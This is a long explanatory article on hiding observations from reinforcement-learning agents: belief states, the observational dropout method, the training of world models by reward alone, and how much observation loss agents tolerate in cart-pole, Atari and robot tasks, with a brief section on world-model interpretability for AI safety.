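# Hiding observations from agents so that their learned world models carry readable, task-relevant state

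## What does it mean to hide observations from an agent, and why would that make its knowledge easier to inspect?

In machine learning, an agent is a program that acts in an environment to achieve a goal. Researchers hide observations from an agent by withholding part of what it would normally see. To continue its task, the agent has to track the missing facts in its memory. The researchers then examine that memory to find out which facts it holds and whether a person can understand them. This experimental method draws on control theory, which has dealt with action under incomplete information since the 1960s, and on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks.

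A driver on a motorway is an example of an agent. The state is the set of facts that determine what can happen next, such as the position and speed of each nearby vehicle and whether the road is wet. An observation is what the driver receives at one moment, such as the view ahead and a glance at the mirror. The policy turns that observation into an action, like braking or changing lane, and the reward is a score for how well the trip goes, high for a quick trip and very low for a collision. If a motorcycle crosses the mirror and enters the blind spot, it is still part of the state but no longer part of the observation. This is called partial observability, which means that the agent's observations show only some of the state, or none of it. A driver who reacts only to the current view may pull out into the motorcycle.

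*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot with the same difficulty in an office building. The robot sometimes overshoots a turn or mistakes a corridor for a corner. If it maps its latest observation straight to an action, it will do the same thing in every place that looks the same. A single best guess about its position would also leave out its uncertainty, which can affect what it should do. For example, if the robot is almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, the sensible action may be to go and read a sign.

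### The belief state

One remedy is to keep the full history of observations and actions. This works, but the history grows at every step and most of it soon becomes irrelevant. A belief state is much smaller. It consists of the probabilities an agent should assign to the possible states, given everything it has seen and done.

Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, proved that an agent loses nothing by replacing its history with a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states. Bowyer (2021), in *Approximation Methods for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs)*, explains that Åström converted a problem with incomplete information about the state into one with complete information, because the agent knows its own belief completely. An action's expected reward is the average of its rewards in the possible states,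 weighted by the belief, and the next belief depends only on the present belief, the action and the new observation. Once the agent has the belief, older history therefore can't change what it ought to do. The proof assumes that the agent computes its belief correctly, which requires knowing how the state changes and how reliable the observations are.

Suppose an object is in either a left box or a right box, and the agent starts with no idea which. A glimpse indicates the correct box 80% of the time. At each step when the agent does not look, the object switches boxes with probability 0.1.

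| Event | Calculation | Belief in "left" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 0.50 |
| Glimpse of "left" | (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) | 0.80 |
| Unseen step | 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 | 0.74 |
| Unseen step | 0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.1 | 0.69 |
| Glimpse of "left" | (0.692 × 0.8) / (0.692 × 0.8 + 0.308 × 0.2) | 0.90 |

The agent updates its belief on unseen steps using only the rule for how the object moves, and on glimpses using Bayes' rule, which reweights each possibility by how well it explains what the agent saw. If the last glimpse had shown "right", the belief in "left" would have fallen to 0.36. If there had been no further glimpses, it would have drifted back towards 0.50, reaching 0.53 after ten unseen steps, when the first look provides almost no information about where the object is. Very different histories can also lead to the same belief. An agent that has never looked and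 one that has just seen "left" and "right" in immediate succession both hold 0.50 and should act alike.

The exact probability matters as well as the side it favours, because an agent that stored only "probably left" could not distinguish a belief of 0.69 from one of 0.90. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a similar puzzle, in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. The rewards are as follows: −100 for opening the tiger's door, 10 for opening the other door and −1 for listening. If the boxes had those payoffs and the agent had one decision left, opening "left" at a belief of 0.69 would have an expected value of about −24, so the agent should look again. At 0.90 the expected value would be −1, the same as for looking again, so the two actions are equally good.

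An agent can still act optimally without storing any probabilities. For the tiger problem with listening that is 85% reliable, Kaelbling and colleagues reduce the best long-run policy to a small graph. Its rule is to keep listening until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other, so the agent only needs a counter. If listening is only 65% reliable, the required lead is five and the graph is larger. The belief state is sufficient for optimal action, but we shouldn't expect to find a probability such as 0.69 stored inside an agent.

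In Bowyer's account, Åström also put bounds on how well an agent can perform with partial observations. Its best possible performance is never better than it would be with full sight of the state, and never worse than under open-loop control, where the agent acts step after step without looking at the environment. A researcher who hides observations from an agent that was already using them well should therefore expect it to perform worse, but hopes to gain a view of its memory in return.

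### World models, and the case for taking looks away

In the box example, the agent had the numbers 0.8 and 0.1 from the start. Most agents must learn such regularities from experience. They do this with a world model, a learned function or internal state that stands in for the environment, for example by predicting the next observation from the last one and the action. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reports no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict.

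The usual way to train one is by prediction. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives the standard objective. From recorded experience, take each history $h_t$, the action $a_t$ that followed it and the observation $o_{t+1}$ that came next, and adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ to maximise

$$\sum \log p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t),$$

the log-probability that the model gave to what really happened. Models that output a single guess usually minimise its distance from the real observation instead. Either way the training signal is a forward-predictive loss, a penalty for the difference between the prediction and the real next observation. In the box example, a well-trained model would give a probability of about 0.62 to a glimpse of "left" after the two unseen steps (0.692 × 0.8 + 0.308 × 0.2). To get such forecasts right after every possible history,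 it has to carry something equivalent to the belief.

A drawback of a forward-predictive loss is that it covers everything in the observation, so a model of motorway driving is penalized for errors about clouds as well as motorcycles. *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (Freeman, Metz and Ha, 2019) proposed that explicit training in prediction might be unnecessary, and that an agent could learn to predict because its task required it.

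The method is based on the hypothesis that an agent doesn't need to remember what it can look at again. A driver with a camera that always shows the blind spot has no reason to keep track of a motorcycle there. Without the camera, the driver has to remember the motorcycle's position to avoid a crash. Hiding observations should therefore make the agent keep the facts it needs in its internal state, where researchers can try to read them.

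There is decent evidence for the first half of this. When Freeman and colleagues let their agent see the real environment often, its world model was not needed for the task and, in their words, "thus is never learned". *MNIST-PRO* (2026), a benchmark in which AI models must identify handwritten digits from partial glimpses, shows a similar tradeoff between observation and memory. When models had less of their visual history available, they often took more exploration steps before answering. They made up for lost memory by looking again, which suggests that an experimenter who wants models to rely on memory must also limit how often they can look.

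Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, measured more directly how facts move into memory. They trained recurrent networks, which pass a set of numbers called a hidden state from each step to the next, to estimate the value of actions in partially observable tasks. Because the tasks had known rules, they could compute the correct belief, exactly in some mazes and approximately in a continuous hiking task. They then estimated the mutual information between hidden state and belief, which is how much knowing one reveals about the other. During training, it rose for variables that mattered to optimal control and fell for variables that did not. Architectures that reached higher mutual information also tended to earn more reward. The networks were not explicitly trained to represent beliefs, so learning to act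 well with partial observations was enough to produce these changes.

Experimenters have four main ways to apply that pressure:

- They can drop frames at random and give the policy the world model's own output at those steps, which Freeman and colleagues call observational dropout.
- They can create an information bottleneck, a limit or price on how many bits about the input may reach the policy.
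- They can remove a whole sense, for instance by making an agent learn to navigate without vision.
- With a language-model agent, they can delete the history and leave only a text belief state, a written summary that the agent updates at each step and acts on.

### Compact, relevant, readable

The second half of the hypothesis is that researchers can read the facts once they are in the learned state. Testing it requires separating three properties that people who praise learned states often conflate, though none implies another. A state is compact if it takes few numbers or words to store. It is task-relevant if it holds the facts that good action depends on; Zhu calls a representation control-sufficient when an agent using it can do as well as one with the full history. A state is readable if a person can tell which facts it holds.

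Zhu gives the extreme case of compactness without relevance, an encoder that always outputs the same constant. Its next output is perfectly predictable, but it is useless for any decision. The full history contains every fact the agent could use, but it is far from compact. Realistic video is readable in the sense that anyone can see what it depicts, yet *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* warns that a generator of striking footage may fail to preserve the hidden state that control depends on. A compact representation can also be unreadable, as a zip file is when opened in a text editor.

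The most important case here is a state that is compact and relevant but unreadable. Freeman and colleagues note that, in their own method, a world model might produce features that no person can interpret, and a sufficiently powerful policy might learn to use them anyway. Nothing in the reward prevents this. Hiding observations pushes an agent to carry relevant facts, and a tight memory limit pushes it to keep them compact, but readability requires something else, such as a storage format imposed by the experimenter. Imposing a format can lower performance. On *MNIST-PRO*, Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview scored 56.0% with textual reasoning alone and 53.0% when it also had to maintain a grid map, although the map improved some other models' predictions.

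Researchers use a probe to find out what an unlabelled internal state contains. A probe is a separate model or test, trained or run afterwards, that checks whether a given fact can be read from the agent's internal state without changing the agent. For the two boxes, a researcher would record the agent's internal numbers and the object's true location over thousands of steps, train a small classifier to predict the location from the numbers, and test it on new episodes. This requires a record of the truth that the agent never sees. In *Textual Belief States for World Models* (2026), for example, the model receives only incomplete text descriptions, while the experimenters log the complete state for evaluation.

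A probe should also be judged against the best score possible. Two unseen steps after a single glimpse, even a perfect reasoner names the right box only 69% of the time, so a probe that scores 69% has recovered all the available information. This is why it helps to compare hidden states with beliefs, as Lambrechts and colleagues did, and not only with the true state. However, their measure, mutual information, doesn't show whether hidden states are easy to read, because it can be high even when only another neural network could extract the facts.

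### Why researchers want a readable world model

In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, the alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis argues that tools for understanding and editing a highly capable AI's world model would be enough to make the AI safe, even if its plans and values stayed opaque. People mostly care about abstract things, like someone's wellbeing, which developers cannot define in terms of sensor readings. If developers could find the relevant concept in the AI's world model, they could train the AI towards it. They could also discard everything except the world model and train a new policy on top of it.

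Ruthenis expects the world model to be the easiest part of the system to read, because every other part has to draw on it. Its concepts would then need a consistent format, and anyone who worked out that format could read the whole world model. He concedes that the evidence from existing models is mixed. When researchers edited a language model's memory to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the text it produced about the tower reflected the new location, but its text about Rome did not mention the tower. If the model kept its facts in a single shared store, the edit should have changed both. He thinks this is partly because researchers have not yet seen the unified world model properly and partly because it becomes useful only at higher levels of capability.

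A more basic objection is that advanced world models are inherently messy, so no tidy account of one exists. In his later *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis answers that people can interpret their own world models, so interpretable ones already exist. People do this by chunking. They split an economy or a living body into parts, understand each part, and then understand the whole in terms of the parts, with every step small enough for working memory. He allows that people may grasp some parts of their models only by intuition, but thinks a model as understandable as one's own would be good enough.

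The reply counts against the claim that complexity alone rules out readable structure. It is a weaker guide to what neural networks will be like, because people read their own world models from the inside. Nobody can yet read what another person knows about the economy from a recording of their neurons, and a researcher studying a trained network is in the same outside position. Ruthenis says that people lack the "key" to neural networks, so his agenda aims to produce a world model in a symbolic language from the start. Experiments that hide observations use far smaller systems and rest on a more modest hypothesis, that controlling what an agent must remember, and in what form, will leave less to decipher.

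## How does observational dropout train a world model without a prediction loss?

Freeman and colleagues trained an agent made of two small neural networks, a policy and a world model. The world model takes an observation and an action, and outputs numbers in the format of the next observation. At random steps, the policy gets those numbers instead of the real observation. The researchers adjusted both networks only to improve the agent's score on its task, and never scored the world model's output for accuracy.

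The main example is swing-up cart-pole. A pole hangs from a cart on a track, and the agent has to push the cart back and forth until the pole swings upright, then keep it balanced. Each observation is five numbers describing where the cart and pole are and how they are moving. The reward is highest when the cart is near the centre of the track and the pole is upright.

### What happens in one step

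1. The policy takes its current observation and outputs an action.
2. The real environment moves to its next state and issues a reward, whether or not the agent will see the result.
3. The world model takes the observation that the policy has just used, together with the action, and outputs a generated observation.
4. The program draws a random number r between 0 and 1. If r is below the peek probability p, the policy gets the real observation next. Otherwise it gets the generated one.
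5. Whichever observation the policy gets also becomes the world model's input at the following step.

A peek therefore resets the world model to the real state, and between peeks the model runs on its own output. Here is how that might go at p = 10%, with made-up values for the pole's angle from upright:

| Step | r | Real angle | Generated angle | Policy gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 150° | 152° | 150° (real) |
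| 2 | 0.62 | 141° | 142° | 142° |
| 3 | 0.35 | 130° | 133° | 133° |
| 4 | 0.91 | 117° | 122° | 122° |
| 5 | 0.07 | 102° | 109° | 102° (real) |

By step 4 the generated angle is 5° off because the model's earlier errors have accumulated. The peek at step 5 removes the error. Training doesn't penalise the error directly. The error reduces the agent's reward only if the push that suits a pole at 122° is a bad push for a pole at 117°.

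The policy receives no signal indicating whether an observation is real or generated by the world model. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which published the paper, pointed out that if an expressive policy could tell the two apart, training would no longer push the world model to predict. Freeman and his co-authors usually kept their policies small to avoid this.

Formally, the method turns the original task into a partially observable one whose state at step t has two parts, $(e_t, v_t)$. The true state of the environment is $e_t$, and $v_t$ is what the policy receives. The environment moves from $e_t$ to $e_{t+1}$ in the usual way. With r drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the second part becomes

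$$
v_{t+1} = \begin{cases} e_{t+1} & \text{if } r < p \\ M_\phi(v_t, a_t) & \text{if } r \ge p \end{cases}
$$

where $a_t$ is the action and $M_\phi$ is the world model with weights $\phi$. The reward is $R(e_t, a_t, e_{t+1})$, which depends only on the action and the true states. The agent earns nothing for a world model that outputs an upright pole while the real one is hanging down.

Freeman and colleagues printed the equation with the inequality reversed, so that the real observation arrives when p < r. Taken literally, this would make p the chance of not looking, which contradicts their definition. They make a similar slip in a caption, where they write that useful cart-pole models came from training under "approximately 3-5% observational dropout". The figure plots peek probability, so those agents missed 95–97% of the frames.

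The world model's only memory is its last output, which is the same size as an observation (five numbers in cart-pole). Any information the agent carries through a gap between observations must therefore fit in that output. This makes the carried state compact and gives it a format people already know how to read, but its numbers may not mean what they would in a real observation.

The slot is also a poor place to keep a belief state, because it holds one observation and has no separate room for probabilities. This limitation is clearest in the researchers' grid world, where the agent sees a 5 × 5 patch of a larger grid and has to collect apples and avoid fires. Their program rounds each of the world model's outputs to 0 or 1, so the model can output "apple" or "no apple" for a cell but can't express a 70% chance of an apple. When a cell moves out of the patch, the slot no longer includes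 it, and the agent forgets it.

### How long the agent goes without looking

Each draw is independent, so the chance that the agent sees none of $k$ given consecutive steps is $(1-p)^k$, and peeks are on average $1/p$ steps apart.

| Peek probability | Average steps from one peek to the next | Chance that 20 given steps in a row go unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | about 1 in a million |
| 30% | 3.3 | 0.08% |
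| 10% | 10 | 12% |
| 5% | 20 | 36% |
| 1% | 100 | 82% |

The gaps between peeks vary widely around the average. In 1,000 steps at p = 10%, the agent would get about 100 peeks, and about 12 of those would be followed by at least 20 unseen steps. About 35% of the policy's inputs would come from ten or more successive passes through the world model ($0.9^{10}$). By then, small errors from each pass can accumulate into a large one.

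World models with a forward-predictive loss are usually trained with teacher forcing, in which the model receives the real previous observation at every step and is scored on its next prediction. It therefore never has to predict from its own mistakes during training. Freeman and colleagues do not use teacher forcing. Their model receives its own output as input from the start of training, and if that output drifts far enough to cause bad actions, the reward falls.

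### How reward alone changes the world model

With a prediction loss, a computer can calculate how a small change to each weight in the network would change the error, and adjust the weights accordingly. Observational dropout provides no such error, so the researchers used population-based REINFORCE, a form of trial and error over whole networks that Ronald Williams proposed in 1992. David Ha, who also co-wrote the observational dropout paper, describes the procedure in *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design* (2018).

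Put all the weights of the policy and the world model into a single list $w$. For each weight $w_j$, keep a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$, which together describe the range of values to try. Then, in each generation:

1. Draw N complete sets of weights from these distributions. Each set is a candidate agent, with its own policy and its own world model.
2. Run every candidate through several full episodes with observational dropout switched on, and average its total reward, $R(w^i)$.
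3. Estimate how the expected reward $J$ would change with each mean and standard deviation:

$$
\nabla_{\mu_j} J \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(w^i)\,\frac{w_j^i-\mu_j}{\sigma_j^2}, \qquad
\nabla_{\sigma_j} J \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(w^i)\,\frac{(w_j^i-\mu_j)^2-\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_j^3}
$$

4. Move each mean and standard deviation a small distance in the direction that raises the expected reward, and draw a new generation.

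Suppose one weight in the world model has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A candidate with 0.6 scores 400 points and a candidate with 0.4 scores 300. The fraction in the first formula is 0.1/0.01 = 10 for the higher value and −10 for the lower one, so the estimate is (400 × 10 − 300 × 10)/2 = 500. Because the estimate is positive, the mean goes up. In practice, two candidates would be too few because all their other weights differ too. Over a large population, those differences tend to average out.

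This calculation has no term for accuracy. A weight in the world model changes only because candidates with higher or lower values of it earned more reward. Training favours accurate predictions to the extent that they lead to better actions, and an inaccurate output that leads to equally good actions earns just as much reward.

Freeman and colleagues had reason to expect that an inaccurate model could still be useful. In an easier version of cart-pole, where the pole starts almost upright, they filled in the equation for the pole's motion with random numbers and worked out a rule for pushing the cart that would balance this imaginary pole. The same rule often balanced the real pole. This method does not work for most tasks, so they let the agent observe the real environment from time to time.

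Averaging scores over several episodes matters because a bad agent can get lucky in one. Ha (2017), in *Evolving Stable Strategies*, trained a two-legged walker on random terrain, which was easier for some candidates than others. When he scored each candidate on one run, the best agent averaged only 220 to 230 points over 100 later trials. When he averaged 16 runs, the best agent passed the 300 points needed to solve the task. Observational dropout adds another kind of luck, since one candidate may see a real observation just as the pole reaches the top while another goes 20 steps without one.

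The networks were tiny by the standards of 2019, let alone today's:

| Task | Hidden units in the policy | World model | Candidates per generation | Episodes per candidate | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing-up cart-pole | 10 | 30 hidden units | 384 | 16 | 10,000 |
| Grid world | 100, then 32 | 10,650 parameters (fully connected) or 1,201 (convolutional) | 8 | 4 | 4,000 |
| Car racing | 10 | 10 hidden units | 64 | 4 | 1,000 |

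These figures come from the paper's appendix, except the two parameter counts, which are in the main text. In the main text's comparison with a model trained on prediction, the cart-pole world model has 120 hidden units. According to the appendix, larger hidden layers made no meaningful difference to performance. In the grid world, the fully connected model processes the whole patch at once. The convolutional model applies one small network at every cell, using only that cell, its four neighbours and the action, so what it learns about movement in one place applies everywhere in the patch.

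Multiplying out the cart-pole row gives about 61 million episodes for one training run. The number is so high partly because reward carries little information. A prediction loss would give the cart-pole model five numbers to match at every step, whereas this search gets one number per candidate after 16 episodes. Ha's *visual evolution strategies* (2017) notes that such methods still do much worse than gradient-based training on many problems where good gradients are available. That doesn't make the method wrong for its purpose, which was to find out whether a model would learn to predict without a prediction loss.

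Car racing needed one extra component because its observations are images. A separate network, a variational autoencoder, compressed each frame to 16 numbers, and the world model output the change in those numbers from one step to the next. The autoencoder had already learned to reconstruct frames from random driving. The car-racing agent therefore benefited from a loss for reconstructing images, but that loss didn't involve predicting the next frame.

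Since one reward trains both networks, one could reasonably describe the pair as a single large policy with no world model, and Freeman and colleagues accept that the boundary is blurred. The argument for calling one half a world model is that its output goes to the policy through the same channel as real observations and has to be usable alongside them.

### Where the idea came from

The name comes from dropout, a method that Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues described in 2014. Dropout switches off random units inside a network during training to keep the network from relying too heavily on any one of them. Observational dropout hides the agent's entire view and replaces it with the world model's output. Ordinary dropout turns all the units back on after training. Freeman and colleagues ran a comparable check on their cart-pole agent and found that its policy still worked when it could see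 every frame.

A closer precedent is a car-racing experiment by Hugo Marques, Julian Togelius and colleagues. Togelius (2007), in *Sensorless but not senseless*, compares it to driving through a dark tunnel with flickering headlights. The team intermittently switched off the sensors of a controller that could already drive a simulated car. They added a second network, a predictor, to supply the missing readings, and trained the predictor in two ways.

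In one version, they recorded the car driving a few laps and trained the predictor to output the next sensor readings from the current readings and action. The car drove a little better than with no predictor. In the other version, they evolved the predictor based on how well it helped the controller drive, and the car drove much better. But the error between the evolved predictor's output and the real readings was "horribly high", so it wasn't predicting them at all.

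Togelius explains that one previous state and action did not contain enough information for accurate prediction, so the evolved predictors helped in some other way. His guesses include that they slowed the car, made it favour turns in one direction, or made it hit walls back end first. The predictors worked on other tracks but not with other controllers, which fits the idea that they exploited how one particular controller drove.

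This is a serious concern for observational dropout, which also trains a gap-filling network on task performance alone. The 2019 experiments differ because they train the policy and the world model together and focus on examining the resulting models. But the 2007 result means that driving well during gaps in observation is not enough to show that the network filling those gaps has learned to predict.

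As with observational dropout, later work on language-model agents found that task scores can rise for reasons that have little to do with accurate prediction, even when the agents are trained to predict. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, trained agents to predict the next observation in two text environments, but gave some of them mismatched targets. Those agents predicted 15.3–61.6% less accurately than agents with the true targets, yet kept substantial gains on the tasks. Trained agents considered more candidate actions and got stuck in loops less often, which may account for some of the improvement.

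Reviewers of the 2019 paper also asked about the predictron, a system that David Silver and colleagues published in 2017, and one called it probably the most similar earlier work. The predictron also learns a model without having to reproduce the next observation. It runs imagined sequences of different lengths and estimates the value of each imagined state, meaning the total reward expected from then on. It keeps these estimates consistent by requiring them to satisfy a Bellman equation, in which a state's value equals the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

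Observational dropout imposes no such condition. The model only has to help the policy earn reward. Observational dropout also ties imagination to the real world more directly, because each imagined stretch ends with a peek that returns the model to a real frame. This helps anyone hoping to read the model, because they can compare each generated observation with the real one the agent missed.

### Hiding frames from a model that does have a prediction loss

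After the rebuttal, one of the NeurIPS reviewers still thought the main open question was whether there was any reason to learn a model this way instead of with an explicit prediction objective. Researchers can also combine the two. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (Hu, 2022) trains a driving agent on camera images and recordings of expert drivers, and hides some of the images from a world model that is already learning to predict.

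Hu's model keeps an internal state and makes two estimates of what the next one will be. The prior uses only the current state. The posterior also uses the real action and the real next observation, so it is better informed. Training penalises the difference between them, in simplified form

$$
D_{KL}\big(\,q(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, o_{t+1}) \;\|\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t)\,\big),
$$

where q is the posterior, p here stands for the prior, and the KL divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero only when the two agree. To reduce this penalty, the model has to forecast what it is about to see. A further term ensures that the state contains enough information to reconstruct the observations and the driver's actions.

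Observation dropout, as Hu calls it, sometimes carries forward a sample from the prior instead of the posterior. The next forecast then starts from a state that missed the latest image, so the same loss trains the model to predict two or more steps ahead. If the model always carried the posterior forward, each forecast would start from a state that included the latest image, and the prior would only have to predict one step ahead. With a dropout rate of 0.25 (a peek probability of 75%), for example, any given three consecutive states would all come from the prior about 1.6% of the time.

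The aim is stable prediction over many steps. Hu reports that the finished model could generate predictions for more than an hour, 2,000 times the length of its training sequences, and that the car could carry out imagined actions in a simulator without driving any worse. Dropout is only one part of the system that produced these results. People can also read the model's state, because a decoder trained on labelled maps turns it into a labelled map of the road and vehicles from above. Hiding images did not make the state readable.

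The two methods therefore need very different dropout rates. Hu's model would learn to predict even if it saw every image, so a modest rate is enough to lengthen its forecasts. In the 2019 method, the world model learns only because observations are hidden.

*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) also randomly masks some sensors or encoded features while training a world model, but does so to help the agent cope when a sensor fails. Across six simulated navigation and driving tasks, agents trained this way learned more slowly at first but finished with similar or slightly higher scores and varied less during training.

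## How many observations can be removed before the agent fails?

The limit depends heavily on the task. Freeman and colleagues trained agents at a range of peek probabilities and tested each one with the same share of frames hidden as in training. Their cart-pole agent could still swing up and balance the pole when it saw one frame in ten. In car racing, the lowest rate they describe as workable is three frames in ten.

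| Task | What the score means | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Swing-up cart-pole | Above about 500, the agent swings the pole up and balances it most of the time | Solved at p = 10%, and half the time at p = 5% |
| Grid world | Near 0, the agent meets apples as often as fires; at 2, it meets two to three times as many apples; an agent with no fires to avoid scores 3 | No pass mark; the convolutional world model scored higher than the fully connected one |
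| Car racing from pixels | Above about 800, the agent gets round the track with occasional errors | Still reached at p = 30% |

The marks of 500 and 800 are the researchers' own rough descriptions of behaviour. The cart-pole result at p = 5% shows that performance does not collapse at a single point.

The grid world has no clear threshold between success and failure. The grid is 12 × 12, with 30 apples and 30 fires, and the agent's 5 × 5 view covers about 17% of the squares. The agent gets 1 point for every step, 6 for an apple and −8 for a fire. The scores in the table are probably averages per step. They cannot be totals, because an episode lasts at least ten steps, which alone would earn at least ten points. An agent that ate an apple every third step and never touched a fire would average 1 + 6/3 = 3.

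That 3 comes from an agent that Freeman and colleagues trained on a grid without fires, as a stand-in for one that avoids every fire. This standard is generous because an agent on the real grid would have to use steps to walk around the fires.

The design of the world model also seems to affect how well the agent copes with missing observations. The fully connected model scored lower than the convolutional one, even though it was much larger and could have come closer to ideal prediction. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Freeman and colleagues saw no significant difference between the two, and added that enough training data would cancel out the convolutional model's initial advantage.

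### Flickering Atari

Four years earlier, Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, hid screens from agents playing Atari video games. Each screen had a 50% chance of being completely obscured, and neither agent had a world model to predict the missing screens. They compared a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each action from a stack of recent screens, with an agent that received one screen at a time but had a recurrent layer to carry information forward.

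In Pong, where the score is points won minus points lost, the recurrent network averaged 12.1 and the DQN −9.9. Both had access to the last ten screens, so the recurrent network made better use of the same history. But Pong was an exception. Across ten flickering games, Hausknecht and Stone found no systematic benefit from recurrence, and in the shooting game Beam Rider the DQN did significantly better, scoring 1,686 points to the recurrent network's 618.

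The recurrent network's scores also show how differently games respond to the same peek probability:

| Game | Every screen visible | p = 50% | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 1,020 | 1,032 | 101% |
| Ms. Pacman | 2,048 | 1,739 | 85% |
| Chopper Command | 2,070 | 1,330 | 64% |
| Beam Rider | 3,269 | 618 | 19% |
| Frostbite | 2,875 | 414 | 14% |

Some of these averages are unreliable. The standard deviation for flickering Frostbite is 494, which is larger than the average score. Frostbite scores also depend heavily on whether the network learns to get past the first level. With every screen visible, the recurrent network's score jumped when it learned this, after about 12,000 episodes. With half the screens hidden, it may never have learned it, which is a different kind of failure from playing a known strategy slightly worse.

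### Why some tasks tolerate longer gaps

Peek probability is measured per step, so the time between observations depends on how long a step lasts. At p = 10%, the average gap of ten steps lasts half a second for an agent that acts 20 times a second and ten seconds for one that acts once a second. Freeman and colleagues do not give the length of their steps in seconds. Islam and Huber (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Representation Learning under Induced Partial Observability*, repeat each action eight times in a cart-pole task and twice in a walking task, so a ten-step gap covers 80 simulator updates in the first task and 20 in the second.

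Randomness in the environment also limits how many observations can be removed. The cart and pole move according to fixed equations, so a perfect model could predict their motion across a gap of any length, and a real one is limited only by its own errors. Car racing generates a new track for every trial, so even a perfect model can't predict a bend that wasn't visible in the last frame the agent saw. In the two-box example, the belief drifts towards 50% for the same reason.

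A single peek also reveals more in some tasks than in others. Each cart-pole observation includes the speeds of the cart and pole, so one peek restores the full state. One screen of Pong shows where the ball is but not where it is going, so the agent needs at least two. At p = 50%, the chance of seeing two or more of the last ten screens is 99%. At p = 10%, it falls to 26%, while the chance of seeing at least one is 65%. A cart-pole agent could therefore cope with a rate at which a Pong agent usually couldn't tell where the ball is going. In the grid world, most of the grid is out of sight even during a peek.

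Finally, the number of observations that can be removed depends on what the agent is doing when it cannot see. Freeman and colleagues explain that balancing an already upright pole is easy and needs only occasional observations, while swinging it up is much harder and forces the agent to rely on its world model. If a difficult manoeuvre takes five steps, the agent has a 59% chance of seeing none of it at p = 10%, but a 17% chance at p = 30%.

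In *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled this timing, which random dropping leaves to chance. They used 900 scenes from 18 simulated kitchen tasks to test robot policies that act on camera images and written instructions. They first recorded how long a policy took to finish each scene with all its cameras. They then replayed the scenes it had solved and permanently cut off some cameras partway through.

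One of these policies, GR00T N1.5, kept more of its successes in pick-and-place tasks when it lost the wrist camera later. It kept 16% when the cut came 30% of the way through, 28% at the 45% point and 34% at the 60% point, partly because a later cut leaves less of the task to do without that camera.

### Hiding observations in training or only at test

All these figures depend on whether the agent has trained with missing observations. Researchers who hide observations only at test measure how much an existing agent relies on them, while hiding them during training can change what the agent learns.

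Hausknecht and Stone trained agents on normal games and then tested them on flickering screens. The agents lost much of their score, although the recurrent network kept more of its score than the DQN at every level of flicker. They also trained the recurrent network on flickering Pong and tested it with more screens visible. It improved as the number of visible screens increased, and played almost perfectly when it could see them all.

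In *OnDeFog*, Yotsufuji, Nishihara and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison using three simulated bodies that hop, walk or run. When a frame is missing, their agent receives the previous one again and a count of how many frames in a row it has missed. They usually trained it at p = 20% and tested it at rates from 100% down to 10%. As frames disappeared, a similar agent trained on complete recordings got much worse, while theirs declined gradually.

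When few frames were missing, the agent trained with gaps scored about the same as the one trained without them, or slightly lower. Yotsufuji and colleagues think they hid too many frames in training for the agent to adapt to nearly complete observations, and they expect the difference to shrink if developers know the real rate of missing frames in advance. Training with gaps mattered more than the count of missed frames. Removing the count clearly hurt performance on two of the six datasets but made little difference on three others.

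Hiding more observations during training can also prepare an agent for longer blackouts. *A Geometric Theory of Cognition for Machine Intelligence* (2025) trained agents at peek probabilities of 80%, 60% and 40%, then tested them on increasingly long blackouts. An agent with no memory deteriorated badly, especially after training at 80% or 60%, while a recurrent agent was much more stable.

Jiang and colleagues separated the effect of training with missing cameras from the effect of extra training. They trained one copy of GR00T N1.5 for another 30,000 steps with one or more cameras missing in 40% of cases, and a second copy for the same number of steps with all cameras working. At test, both copies could receive predicted images in place of missing ones. When the wrist camera failed 30% of the way through, the copy trained with missing cameras kept about 46% of its successes and the other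 copy kept 29%. When the third-person cameras failed, the figures were 52% and 32%.

With every camera working, the original policy solved 45.0% of scenes and the copy trained with missing cameras solved 54.4%. A control that had the additional training without missing cameras reached 53.2%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the additional training. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training with missing cameras may have made the policy rely less on superficial cues, but that could explain only a small part of the improvement. Such training can't replace information that no remaining sensor provides. For another policy, π0.5, it more than doubled the share of pick-and-place successes that survived losing the third-person cameras early, but it didn't help with losing the wrist camera early.

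Performance also depends on what the agent receives in place of a missing observation. *Dreaming the Unseen* (2026) replaced some of a robot policy's real observations with ones imagined by its built-in world model. The policy succeeded in 92.3% of simulated robot-arm tasks at p = 90%, 89.4% at p = 50% and 61.4% when all its observations were imagined. On a harder set of tasks, replacing 10% of the observations raised success from 77.8% to 95.2%. The paper attributes this gain to the world model smoothing the robot's movements, which suggests that a good prediction can be at least as useful as a real observation.

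### Hiding observations to train a better world model

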